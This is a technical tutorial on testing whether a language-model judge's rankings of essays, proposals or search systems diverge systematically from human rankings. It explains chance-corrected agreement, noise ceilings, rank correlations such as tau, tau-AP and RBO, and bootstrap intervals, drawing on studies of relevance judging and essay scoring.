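# Checking whether a model's ranking diverges systematically from human rankings

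## Model rankings, human rankings and the noise in both

A model ranking is an ordering of items, such as essays, search results, research proposals or other AI systems, that an AI model produces. People used to rank such items themselves, but now they often leave the work to a language model because it can rank thousands in the time a person needs for a few. The model that makes the underlying judgments is called the judge.

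No model judge reproduces a human ranking exactly, but people also rank things differently from one another, so a mismatch alone doesn't indicate a problem. Auditors need to determine whether the judge departs from people in a consistent direction, for instance by ranking short essays too low, or whether the two rankings differ only by chance. They usually have few human labels to work with (a human label is one person's judgment of one item or one pair), and some of those labels are wrong.

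### How a judge produces a ranking

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research, a task that people also find hard. A model wrote 135 proposals. Ten experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher reported strong confidence and gave scores at least two points apart. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model in the August 2026 test, chose the researcher's preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Other experienced researchers would do so in an estimated 77%.

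A judge can score proposals one at a time, choose between two, or put a longer list in order in a single answer, which is a listwise judgment. Baig and colleagues ran their pairs both as direct choices and as separate scores, and Fable 5 did about equally well (60% and 58%). Scoring requires far fewer judgments, since the 50 proposals in the test need only 50 scores but form 1,225 possible pairs. *ListK* (2026), a paper on sorting documents with language models, favours lists for their efficiency. One ordering of eight documents settles all 28 pairs among them and carries about as much information as 15 well-chosen comparisons. But the paper also says that general-purpose models are poor at listwise ranking and tend to return documents in roughly the order the prompt listed them in.

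*Expanding Relevance Judgments for Medical Case-based Retrieval Task with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) points out that what a judge sees and what it returns are separate choices. A judge given ten proposals may return ten scores, a full ranking, or only its top choice. The top choice is enough to award a prize, but it can't be used to draw up a waiting list because it leaves the other nine proposals unranked.

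Proposals are single outputs, so an ordering of them is an item ranking. A system ranking orders the systems that produced the outputs, by combining many item judgments. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) sets out the procedure. Every system answers the same instructions, the judge compares the answers (sometimes always against those of one fixed system), and a formula turns the verdicts into one number per system. The Bradley-Terry model is a standard choice of formula. It gives each system i a strength sᵢ and sets

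P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

The model's predictions depend only on differences in strength. Equal strengths give an even chance, and a lead of 1.1 gives odds of 3 to 1. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Sorting by strength then gives the ranking. Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four, and B beats C in three out of four. The fitted lead is 1.1 each time, so A leads C by 2.2, and the model predicts that A would win nine comparisons in ten against C, even though nobody has compared them. An incomplete set of comparisons can therefore yield a complete order. The formula works just as well for essays or proposals, and the Plackett-Luce model extends it to listwise judgments.

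A Bradley-Terry ranking assumes that one number per item, its strength, explains every result. It can't faithfully represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. More important for an audit, the strengths reflect whatever the judge favours. If the judge likes long answers, wordier systems get higher strengths, and you can't tell from the fitted numbers how much of that is due to length rather than quality.

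### Whose ranking counts, and for what

The human reference, which is the ordering that a chosen group of people would give if an auditor could ask enough of them, is a better standard for a model than one person's ranking. Nobody observes it directly, so auditors estimate it from labels. Uto (2026) uses the same idea for essay marks in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, where an essay's true score is the average it would get over a whole population of raters, and any one rater's mark is that score plus an error.

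The auditor has to name the population that the human ranking is meant to represent. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A second reading or a few more raters would remove most of that disagreement. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and another 21% from different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. Adding raters would not remove these differences, because the estimate would settle on the group's own mix of views, which another group may not share. The ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and Baig and colleagues accept that this group may not represent the field. An auditor who doesn't name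 the group cannot say whether a model diverges from people in general or only from the people who supplied the labels.

The auditor also has to say what the ranking is for, because that determines which errors matter. Suppose a funder has 200 applications and money for ten. Swapping places 150 and 160 changes nothing, but swapping places 10 and 11 changes who gets a grant. If the funder publishes the whole list, every swap matters a little, and if only two finalists remain, only the comparison between them matters. Errors may well occur in the places that matter most. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025), a study of search evaluation, filled gaps in human relevance labels with automatic ones. This mainly disturbed results at the very top ranks, where the question is which search system best finds the single most relevant document. Measures over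 larger sets of results held up. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises the related concern that a judge can look accurate on a large and varied collection of systems because most of the comparisons are easy, while the people who use the ranking often want to choose between a few strong systems that are close together.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure of a judge is its agreement rate, the share of pairs that it and a human label order the same way. The number is hard to read without knowing how noisy the labels are. Take an invented case. On any pair of essays, each person sides with the majority of the group 75% of the time, the model sides with the majority 90% of the time, and all the errors are independent. The model agrees with a single person when both are right or both are wrong:

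0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

If each person independently sides with the majority on 75% of pairs, two people agree on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of pairs. A model that always sided with the majority would agree with a single person on 75%, the highest rate possible. A model with 70% agreement is therefore better than any individual rater and only five points below the maximum, even though 70% looks mediocre.

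A model can therefore match human labels more often than two people agree with each other, although evaluators often treat agreement between people as the upper limit. The 77% in *TASTE* is an estimate of how often other researchers match the labels, and a model that captured the group's shared view could in principle beat it. The estimate also depends on the method. Baig and colleagues get 77% when they draw each proposal's score at random from researchers outside the original discussion, and 83% when they use only the 50 of 92 pairs for which another researcher scored both proposals.

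The ceiling can be calculated from how often two people agree only if every pair is equally hard. The invented pairs are, so 62.5% agreement correctly gives a ceiling of 75%. If people were instead unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, the average person would still side with the majority (or, on the split pairs, with one arbitrary half) 75% of the time, so the ceiling would still be 75%. But two people would now agree on 75% of pairs, and the same calculation would put the ceiling at about 85%. Only several labels on the same pair can show which situation holds.

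Two models can make the same number of errors but on different pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and 200 of them set a short essay against a long one. The majority prefers the short essay in 100 of those 200 pairs and the long essay in the other 100. The table uses invented numbers to compare two models that each get 100 pairs wrong.

| | Errors scattered evenly | All errors on short essays |
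| --- | --- | --- |
| Short essay wrongly placed below a long one | 10 pairs | 100 pairs |
| Short essay wrongly placed above a long one | 10 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Errors on other pairs | 80 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Agreement with the majority | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with a single person | 70% | 70% |

The agreement rate is the same in both columns, but in the right-hand column no short essay ranks above a long one. The choice of model would therefore matter a great deal to a pupil who writes short essays.

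The left-hand column shows random error, which is disagreement that has no consistent direction and averages out as judgments accumulate. A short essay is as likely to win a comparison unfairly as to lose one, so its estimated Bradley-Terry strength ends up close to the correct value. The right-hand column shows systematic divergence, which is disagreement with the human reference that runs in a consistent direction for some kind of item and does not shrink with more model judgments. If the model underrates short essays, for example, more comparisons would only reduce the uncertainty around their low rankings.

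*TASTE* contains an apparent case of systematic divergence. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall rate was 60%, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Random error would move accuracy towards 50%, so it doesn't explain a rate well below that. Baig and colleagues trace part of the problem to the question. They instructed both the human raters and the models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models still gave this heavy weight. When the team hid the question, accuracy across the models rose by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. The sample is small and some pairs share a proposal, but a consistent preference explains the size and direction of the effect better than chance does.

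Asking the judge again does not reveal such errors. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers. They measured how strongly each judge favoured one position and, for most of the 21, how consistently it repeated its own verdicts. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most consistent of those they checked for repetition, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21. Its share of wins for the first answer was 19 percentage points away from the even split that a fair judge would produce. It was consistent partly because it made the same mistake each time. An evaluator can correct for position bias by showing every pair in both orders and combining the verdicts. This does not correct for a preference for long essays, because changing the order does not change an essay's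 length.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Part of any agreement rate is luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes the luck out:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the agreement observed and pₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

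In another invented example, a judge and a teacher each pass 90 of 100 essays and give the same verdict on 88. If each passed essays at random at that rate, both would pass an essay 81% of the time and both would fail it 1% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each had passed only 50 essays, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a paper on undesirable behaviour in AI systems, had six people and a judge label model responses for rule violations. The judge agreed with people on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76).

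For pairwise choices with shuffled positions and no ties, chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. This equals the share of pairs ordered the same way minus the share ordered oppositely, which is also what Kendall's tau measures between two whole rankings. The 70% in the essay example becomes 0.40, the 62.5% between two people becomes 0.25, and the perfect model's 75% becomes 0.50. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but noisy labels still limit how high it can go. It also doesn't show whether errors lean in one direction, so the model with scattered errors and the model that marks down every short essay both get 0.40.

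Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement was higher than kappa for all 21 of their judges. On MT-Bench, a collection of 2,391 comparisons in which experts picked the better of two chatbot answers or declared a tie, the gap ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points, with a mean of 38.6. The gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, and about 10 on RewardBench, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

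They attribute the MT-Bench gap to chance agreement, but chance alone would not produce a gap that large. With chance agreement at about one third, as they estimate, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78, but they report 0.48. Ties are a likelier explanation. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. With ties included, a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to agreement on about 65% of comparisons. RewardBench has no ties, and the best judge's raw agreement of 95.6% there predicts a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90. A gap of ten points is thus a fairer guide than one of 39 to the effect of chance correction alone on a strong judge's score on two-way choices. Anyone who compares an agreement rate with a kappa should first check that both treat ties the same way.

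In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. MT-Bench records which answer experts preferred, while JudgeBench records which answer was correct, so a judge that passes an audit against one reference may fail against the other.

A judge can also have a low kappa on single comparisons and still rank systems much as people do. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on 4,000 contests among nine systems. The median kappa was 0.217, yet two of the judges ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as people did. Another ordered 15 of the 36 differently from people. According to the paper, such a result from nine systems cannot show whether the disagreement is systematic or random. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers*, a rule that marks every unjudged document as irrelevant agreed with human labels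 worse than chance would (a coefficient of −0.34), but the ranking of search systems it produced still correlated with the human one at 0.70 on some measures. Averaging over many items can hide many errors in individual judgments, so a good system ranking is weak evidence that those judgments are sound.

### Correcting a correlation for noisy labels

When judge and people both give scores, the natural measure is a correlation, and the ceiling comes back in another form. Uto derives it from the model of a true score plus an error. The reliability of a set of marks is the share of their variance that comes from true scores:

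reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

Averaging the marks of J raters divides the error variance by J, so reliability rises with each added rater. A model that predicted every true score perfectly would correlate with the averaged marks at the square root of their reliability, and no model can be expected to do better.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) allows an unusually direct check because it uses 80 raters' scores for second-language speech. A single rater's fluency scores had a reliability of 0.371, which implies a reliability of about 0.54 for the average of two raters. A perfect model would correlate at 0.74 with that two-rater average and at 0.99 with the average of all 80. Uto gives a formula for the expected correlation between the raters' average and a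 model whose errors are as large as one rater's. It is the square root of the product of single-rater reliability and the reliability of the average. For fluency, the predicted correlation is 0.60, and the actual correlation between one rater and the 80-rater consensus was 0.62.

This second figure is the sensible bar when a model is to replace one rater, and it is usually higher than the agreement between two raters. Uto computed these figures for two public collections of student essays, using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps in score more than small ones. On the first collection, ASAP, two raters agreed at 0.754 on average, the bar for replacing one rater was 0.805 and the ceiling was 0.926. The strongest scoring system in the comparison reached 0.817. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, the raters agreed at 0.501, the bar was 0.577, the ceiling was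 0.816 and the strongest system reached 0.685. The two systems' results come from slightly different set-ups, so small differences mean little. Both systems exceed the agreement between raters, and both are more than 0.10 below the ceiling set by label noise.

An auditor can also work in the other direction and estimate what the correlation would be without noise. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904, and Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, examine when it holds:

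corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

In an invented example, a judge's scores correlate at 0.60 with the average of two teachers' scores. The teachers' average has a reliability of 0.72, and the judge's scores have a reliability of 0.95 across repeated runs. Correcting for noise in both gives 0.60 / √(0.72 × 0.95), or about 0.73, which estimates how closely the judge's long-run average scores would follow the human reference. If the organisation will run the judge only once per essay, the judge's noise will affect the scores pupils get, so the auditor should correct only for noise in the teachers' scores, which gives 0.71. In both cases, noise in the teachers' scores leaves much of the disagreement unexplained. The correction does not show whether the remaining disagreement is concentrated in short essays, in one topic or nowhere in particular.

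The correction assumes that errors average to zero for every item, are independent between the judge and people, and do not shift a whole batch of scores together, as a harsh rater does to every essay in one pile. Uto's ceilings also assume that errors are independent between raters. Shared bias violates this independence. If two teachers both mark down short essays more than the wider group would, their agreement makes reliability look high, and the formula counts their shared error as part of the true score. If the judge has the same bias, its correlation with the teachers rises, which hides its divergence from the wider group. Discussion between raters creates a milder version of this problem, so Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's revised labels only against those of researchers who had talked in a different pair. People may also disagree more about some items than others. *Rho-Perfect*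 (Cumlin, 2026) derives a ceiling for that case, and the square of this ceiling estimates the correlation between one round of human ratings and a second, independent round.

Small samples can also make the correction fail, because dividing by a reliability close to zero can produce almost any value. Li and Ni applied Spearman's formula to two measures of how hard images are for a neural network to learn, with about 500 images in each of 100 classes and two training runs per measure. In 70 of the classes the corrected correlation was greater than 1 in absolute value, which is impossible, and the largest was about 24,000. Their replacement method corrects only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero. It then divides by the upper end of each one's confidence interval, so it tends to correct too little rather than too much. In simulations with 500 items, its error was less than half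 that of the uncorrected correlation. In an audit with two raters and forty essays, the reliabilities will often not be significantly above zero, and the auditor should then report the uncorrected correlation and collect more labels.

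## Measuring agreement with rank correlations

Kappa and the correlation of scores compare a judge with people on single items or pairs. When both have produced a complete ranking, an auditor can compare the rankings directly using a rank correlation, which summarises their agreement in one number. Rank correlation measures differ in how they penalise mistakes, so the same two rankings can score 0.99 on one and 0.78 on another.

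### The formulas

Kendall's tau counts pairs. Ten items form 45 pairs, and n items form N = n(n − 1)/2. If two rankings order C pairs alike and D pairs oppositely, then

τ = (C − D) / N.

If there are no ties, the two rankings disagree on (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs, so a tau of 0.90 means they disagree on one pair in twenty. Tau is the measure to use when every pair matters equally and you want to know how often the model and people agree on the better of two items picked at random.

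Many judges score on a short scale and give several items the same score. Tau-b allows for such ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)),

where T₁ and T₂ count the pairs that each ranking leaves tied. In an invented case, people rank ten proposals from first to tenth, and a judge only marks each one strong or weak, correctly separating the top five from the bottom five. It orders 25 pairs correctly and ties the other 20, so tau-b is 25 / √(25 × 45), or 0.75. If a funder then broke the ties at random, the finished list would have an expected tau of only 25/45, or 0.56. Tau-b is a fair description of the judge's scores, but the lower figure describes the list that applicants will see.

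Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation applied to positions in the two lists. Without ties, and with dᵢ as the difference between item i's two positions,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Because rho squares the differences in rank, one long move lowers it more than several short ones. In a list of ten items, swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on reverses five pairs, which gives a tau of 0.778 and a rho of 0.939. Moving the first item down to sixth place also reverses five pairs, so tau is again 0.778, but rho falls to 0.818. Rho is therefore useful for detecting items that have moved a long way.

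Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson introduced tau-AP in 2008 for cases where the top of the list matters most. The auditor goes down the model's list from second place. For the item in place i, C(i) is the number of items above it that people also put above it. Then

τ_AP = (2 / (n − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1, with the sum running from i = 2 to n.

Each place has the same weight in the coefficient, but second place involves only one pair while tenth place involves nine, so a misordered pair near the top lowers the coefficient more.

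Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the sets of items at the top of each list. If A_d is the share of items that the two top-d lists have in common,

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A_d, with the sum running over every depth d from 1.

The auditor chooses p, between 0 and 1, to set how far down the comparison reaches. The average depth is 1/(1 − p), which is about three places for p = 0.7 and ten for p = 0.9. RBO suits rankings whose readers look at the first few results and then stop. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) reports tau as its main measure, along with rho, and RBO at p = 0.9 for stability among the leading systems.

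### One swap among ten proposals

Suppose people rank ten proposals, A to J, and the judge returns the same list with two neighbours swapped. One of the 45 pairs is now in the wrong order, so tau is (44 − 1)/45, or 0.956, wherever the swap occurs. Two proposals have each moved one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 2, and rho is 1 − 12/990, or 0.988.

For tau-AP the position matters. If the judge swaps the top two, its list begins B, A, C:

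- In second place is A, with only B above it. People put B below A, so this place scores 0/1 = 0.
- Each of the eight places from third to tenth has only the right proposals above it and scores 1.
- The sum is 8, and tau-AP is (2/9) × 8 − 1 = 0.778.

If the judge swaps the bottom two, its list ends H, J, I:

- Each of the eight places from second to ninth scores 1. (J, now ninth, has A to H above it, which is correct.)
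- In tenth place is I, with nine proposals above it. Eight of them belong there and J does not, so this place scores 8/9.
- The sum is 8.889, and tau-AP is (2/9) × 8.889 − 1 = 0.975.

For RBO, swapping the top two makes the two top-1 lists entirely different and leaves every longer list with the same members. Only A₁ changes, from 1 to 0, which removes 1 − p and leaves an RBO of exactly p. (This treats the lists as agreeing beyond tenth place.)

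| Proposals swapped | Tau | Rho | Tau-AP | RBO, p = 0.9 | RBO, p = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st and 2nd | 0.956 | 0.988 | 0.778 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| 5th and 6th | 0.956 | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| 9th and 10th | 0.956 | 0.988 | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

RBO needs some care on short lists. It runs from 0 to 1, not from −1 to 1. Two complete lists of the same ten items must eventually overlap, so even a fully reversed list would score 0.51 at p = 0.9 and 0.11 at p = 0.7.

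### Easy pairs and the order at the top

A ranking of 75 systems contains 2,775 pairs, and only 190 of them compare two of the top 20 systems. If a judge ordered the top 20 at random and got every other pair right, its expected tau would still be 0.93.

The best evidence comes from search evaluation, much of it from TREC, an evaluation series run by the US standards agency NIST. Assessors label documents as relevant or not, and a metric turns the labels into a score for each search system. Researchers then check whether a model's labels would put the systems in the same order as the assessors' labels. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) did this for a 2024 TREC track with UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade passages. The study measured quality by tau against the NIST ranking and found a tau of 0.89 over 75 systems.

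Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, recalculated tau for the systems that people had ranked highest. It was about 0.85 for the top 60, 0.51 for the top 20 and 0.56 for the top 15. A tau of 0.51 means the two rankings disagree on about one pair in four. The system that ranked first with the model's labels ranked fifth with human labels. Another system, which its team had built to exploit model judges, fell from fifth to 28th.

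Some of this drop would probably occur with any second set of labels. Strong systems have similar scores, and people had labelled only 27 queries, so a second human panel might also have reordered the top 20. Some systems may have reached the top 20 by luck on those queries. Clarke and Dietz note the lack of error bars, and we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the judge without a tau between two human panels for the same 20 systems. But their result still shows that a correlation of 0.89 over all systems is poor evidence about the order of the top systems.

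Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, applied top-weighted measures to five years of TREC's Deep Learning track, using labels from GPT-4. When they scored the systems with nDCG, which gives most credit for highly relevant results near the top, tau was between 0.80 and 0.90 and tau-AP between 0.77 and 0.85. With average precision, which counts a document only as relevant or not, tau was between 0.62 and 0.85 and tau-AP between 0.49 and 0.72. RBO at p = 0.7 ranged from 0.11 to 0.97, and some systems moved more than 40 places.

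In these data, GPT-4 had labelled only queries that people had not, so the two rankings are based on different queries, which may account for much of the disagreement. On the 2019 track, where Otero and colleagues found their lowest tau of 0.62, *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.946 for UMBRELA, using a similar metric and the same queries for both rankings. The two studies also use different judges and metric cutoffs, but these differences are probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

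Newer judges still agree less with people about the order of the top systems. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude models with short programs that a model writes once for each query. Claude Sonnet 5.5, grading one passage at a time, had a tau of 0.90 to 0.95 and a tau-AP of 0.88 to 0.91 on the tracks from 2019 to 2021. The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 had a tau of 0.917 on the 2020 track, but a tau-AP of only 0.758. On the ten systems that people ranked highest, tau was lower for every automatic method and varied from year to year.

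Changing the labels can also change which differences between systems are significant. Otero and colleagues tested every pair of systems at the 5% level, once with human labels and once with GPT-4's. GPT-4's labels reproduced 80% to 98% of the differences that were significant with human labels, depending on year and metric. But they also gave a significant difference for 54% to 94% of the pairs that did not differ significantly with human labels. GPT-4 had labelled several times as many queries, and a larger sample makes small differences significant. With equal numbers of queries, the rate was still 36% to 72%.

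Otero and colleagues call these false positives, which assumes that the human result is the truth. A non-significant difference may only mean that 50 or so queries were too few to detect it, and the use of different queries also makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) found the opposite on the 2021 track, where metrics separated fewer systems with labels from GPT-3.5, a much older model, than with human labels. The direction of the effect therefore isn't settled, and an auditor who plans to publish significance tests should run them with both sets of labels on the same queries.

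### Pooling across prompts

A judge often has to choose among answers to one prompt, as in best-of-n selection, where a system generates n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that it can be misleading to check such a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over all prompts at once, as teams commonly do.

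Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Over all answers its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would accept. The study then measured recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge secures:

recovery = (quality of judge's pick − quality of random pick) / (quality of best answer − quality of random pick),

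with each quality averaged over prompts. Recovery was 21%. The judge chose the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, where blind choice among four would manage about 25%.

The cause is that prompts differ more than answers do. Some prompts get poor answers from every system and others get good ones, and the judge and the reference scores both reflect this. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The overall correlation splits into two parts:

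r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19).

The correlation within prompts was 0.27, so the second part is only 0.06. A judge that couldn't tell apart answers to the same prompt would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41. An audit that pools several essay questions can have the same problem if one question is harder than the rest. Calculating tau-b separately for each prompt and averaging the results avoids this, and gives 0.26 in Landesberg's data.

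Ties made selection worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of all pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied 16%. Comparing answers directly does not reliably fix this. In one test on 7,000 pairs, it cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But when GPT-5 compared all six pairs among four answers, on 40 prompts, recovery was 69%, compared with 80% from separate scores.

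Easy pairs inflate this correlation as well. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at choosing among the other four.

The reference scores in this study probably came from GPT-5 rather than from people, because the data match a set that *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes as scored by GPT-5. The argument about pooling holds whoever supplies the scores, but the 21% should not be read as a measure of how well GPT-5 picks the answers that people prefer.

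### The metric behind the ranking

A system ranking depends on labels and also on the metric that turns them into scores. Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NORMASTCU*, tested four metrics on a collection of 14,469 documents from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors graded the results of 46 queries as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant, and their average grades served as the reference. Three models, each with two prompts, graded the same 812 pairs of query and document. The team then ranked 15 search systems with each set of labels, using these metrics:

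- P@10, the share of the first ten results that are relevant.
- R@10, the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first ten results.
- nDCG@10, which credits the first ten results by grade and position.
- MRR, which depends only on how high the first relevant document appears.

The table shows the range of tau against the reference ranking for the six model-prompt combinations and for the four individual experts.

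| Metric | Six model judges | Four single experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P@10 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| R@10 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.16 to 0.92 |
| nDCG@10 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.94 |
| MRR | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.77 to 0.92 |

Four of the six model judges reached 0.90 on nDCG@10 and four on MRR, but none did on P@10 or R@10. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that model labels are suitable for the two metrics that account for position but not for the other two. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) later tested a different judge on this collection and a second one, and found taus of 0.90 to 0.93 for nDCG@10 and MRR.

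The models graded too generously, which plausibly hurts some metrics more than others. P@10 gives a wrongly accepted document full credit even in tenth place, where nDCG@10 gives it little. But the systems' P@10 scores were also very close. The four best systems differed by at most two relevant documents among the 460 results each returned, so almost any change of labels would reorder them. With 15 systems, a tau of 0.87 differs from one of 0.92 by about three pairs out of 105.

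MRR was one of the safer metrics for the Brazilian court, but on the Deep Learning track it gave lower agreement than average precision. Meng and colleagues found that UMBRELA's tau in 2019 was 0.946 with average precision and 0.832 with MRR, and in 2022 the figures were 0.905 and 0.774. An auditor should therefore test the metric that the organisation will use, on the organisation's own data, and not rely on a tau obtained with another metric.

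### A bootstrap interval for tau

Every tau comes from a limited sample and needs an interval. The bootstrap imitates a repeat of the study. For a system ranking the steps are:

1. Draw as many queries as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Score every system on the drawn queries, once with the human labels and once with the judge's.
3. Rank the systems both ways and calculate tau.
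4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the taus is a 95% interval.

Fernandes and colleagues resampled their 46 queries 10,000 times and reported 90% intervals. They used BCa, a bootstrap variant that adjusts the interval's ends for bias and skew, which matters because tau cannot exceed 1. Most of the model judges' intervals extended below 0.9, including several whose observed tau was above 0.9. On nDCG@10, only one of the six intervals lay entirely above 0.9.

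The choice of what to resample depends on what the claim should cover. To claim that the judge would rank these same systems correctly on other queries, the auditor resamples queries. All the answers to a query or prompt have to stay together because they are not independent. Landesberg resampled whole prompts for this reason. To compare two judges, the auditor uses the same resamples for both and computes a confidence interval for the difference in tau.

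If the claim is about other items of the same kind, such as next year's essays, the auditor resamples items. A resample can include the same essay more than once. The copies are tied in both rankings, so the auditor uses tau-b, which drops tied pairs of this kind. Small samples give wide intervals. In the example of ten proposals with one pair of neighbours swapped, 59% of the draws leave out at least one of the two swapped proposals, and tau is then exactly 1. Other draws include several copies of both, so the swap is counted several times. The observed tau is 0.956, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.78 to 1.00.

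If the claim is about people beyond the panel, the auditor resamples people, keeping all of each person's labels together. An interval based only on resampling queries treats the panel as fixed and leaves out the uncertainty from which people were chosen. Four experts allow only 35 different resampled panels, so the result would be very rough, and recruiting more people would help more than any refinement of the method. When a claim covers both new queries and new people, each draw should resample both.

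### Where 0.8 and 0.9 come from

Researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent when tau is 0.9 and as noticeably different when it is below 0.8. Fernandes and colleagues attribute this convention to Ellen Voorhees of NIST. Its background is her 1998 finding, recounted in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), that people disagree about which documents are relevant but their disagreements hardly affect the order of the systems. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* cites a comparison of two types of human labels in which kappa was only 0.52, but tau was 0.90 when systems were ranked by average precision. On such collections, a tau of 0.9 is roughly the agreement between rankings produced by two sets of human labels. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) proposes 0.9 as a minimum for replacing human labels with a model's.

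That is a reasonable argument for 0.9 on a TREC collection with dozens of systems of very different quality, but it doesn't carry over to ten grant proposals. A judge that put the best proposal third and the rest in order would have a tau of 0.91, and one that put it fifth would still have 0.82.

The lower threshold is weaker still. Agichtein and colleagues included a crude rule that grades passages by how similar their numerical representations are to the query's. Its labels agreed poorly with human ones, at 0.38 and 0.25 on a chance-corrected scale for the 2019 and 2020 tracks, yet its taus were 0.87 and 0.86. On the 2021 track its tau was 0.70. Two of the four Brazilian experts had a tau of 0.54 on nDCG@10. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore have passed the crude rule in two of the three years and rejected those two experts. Each of them had left about 90 of the 812 pairs unlabelled, which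 may partly explain their low taus.

A better standard is the tau that people achieve on the same items with the same metric. The auditor leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person's ranking and the judge's ranking with the average of the others. Including a person's own labels in the reference makes that person look better, as happened with the Brazilian experts. An interval on the difference between the two taus shows whether the judge does worse than a person would, and the comparison already accounts for how many items there are and how close together they lie.

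## Testing whether disagreement is systematic or random

A judge that does worse than a person on the same items may be diverging systematically or making only random errors. An auditor who suspects a particular bias, such as ranking short essays too low, can test for it directly. Otherwise, the auditor needs an overall test that compares the observed disagreement with the amount that chance alone would produce.

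### Simulating a judge that errs at random

Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim ran such a test in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, comparing five judges from three providers with human votes. They used 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, each with a single user's vote. Each judge evaluated every contest with the responses in both orders. Han and Kim counted a tie if the judge picked different winners in the two orders or gave a tie in either. They then fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to the votes and to each judge's verdicts, and compared the resulting rankings of nine systems.

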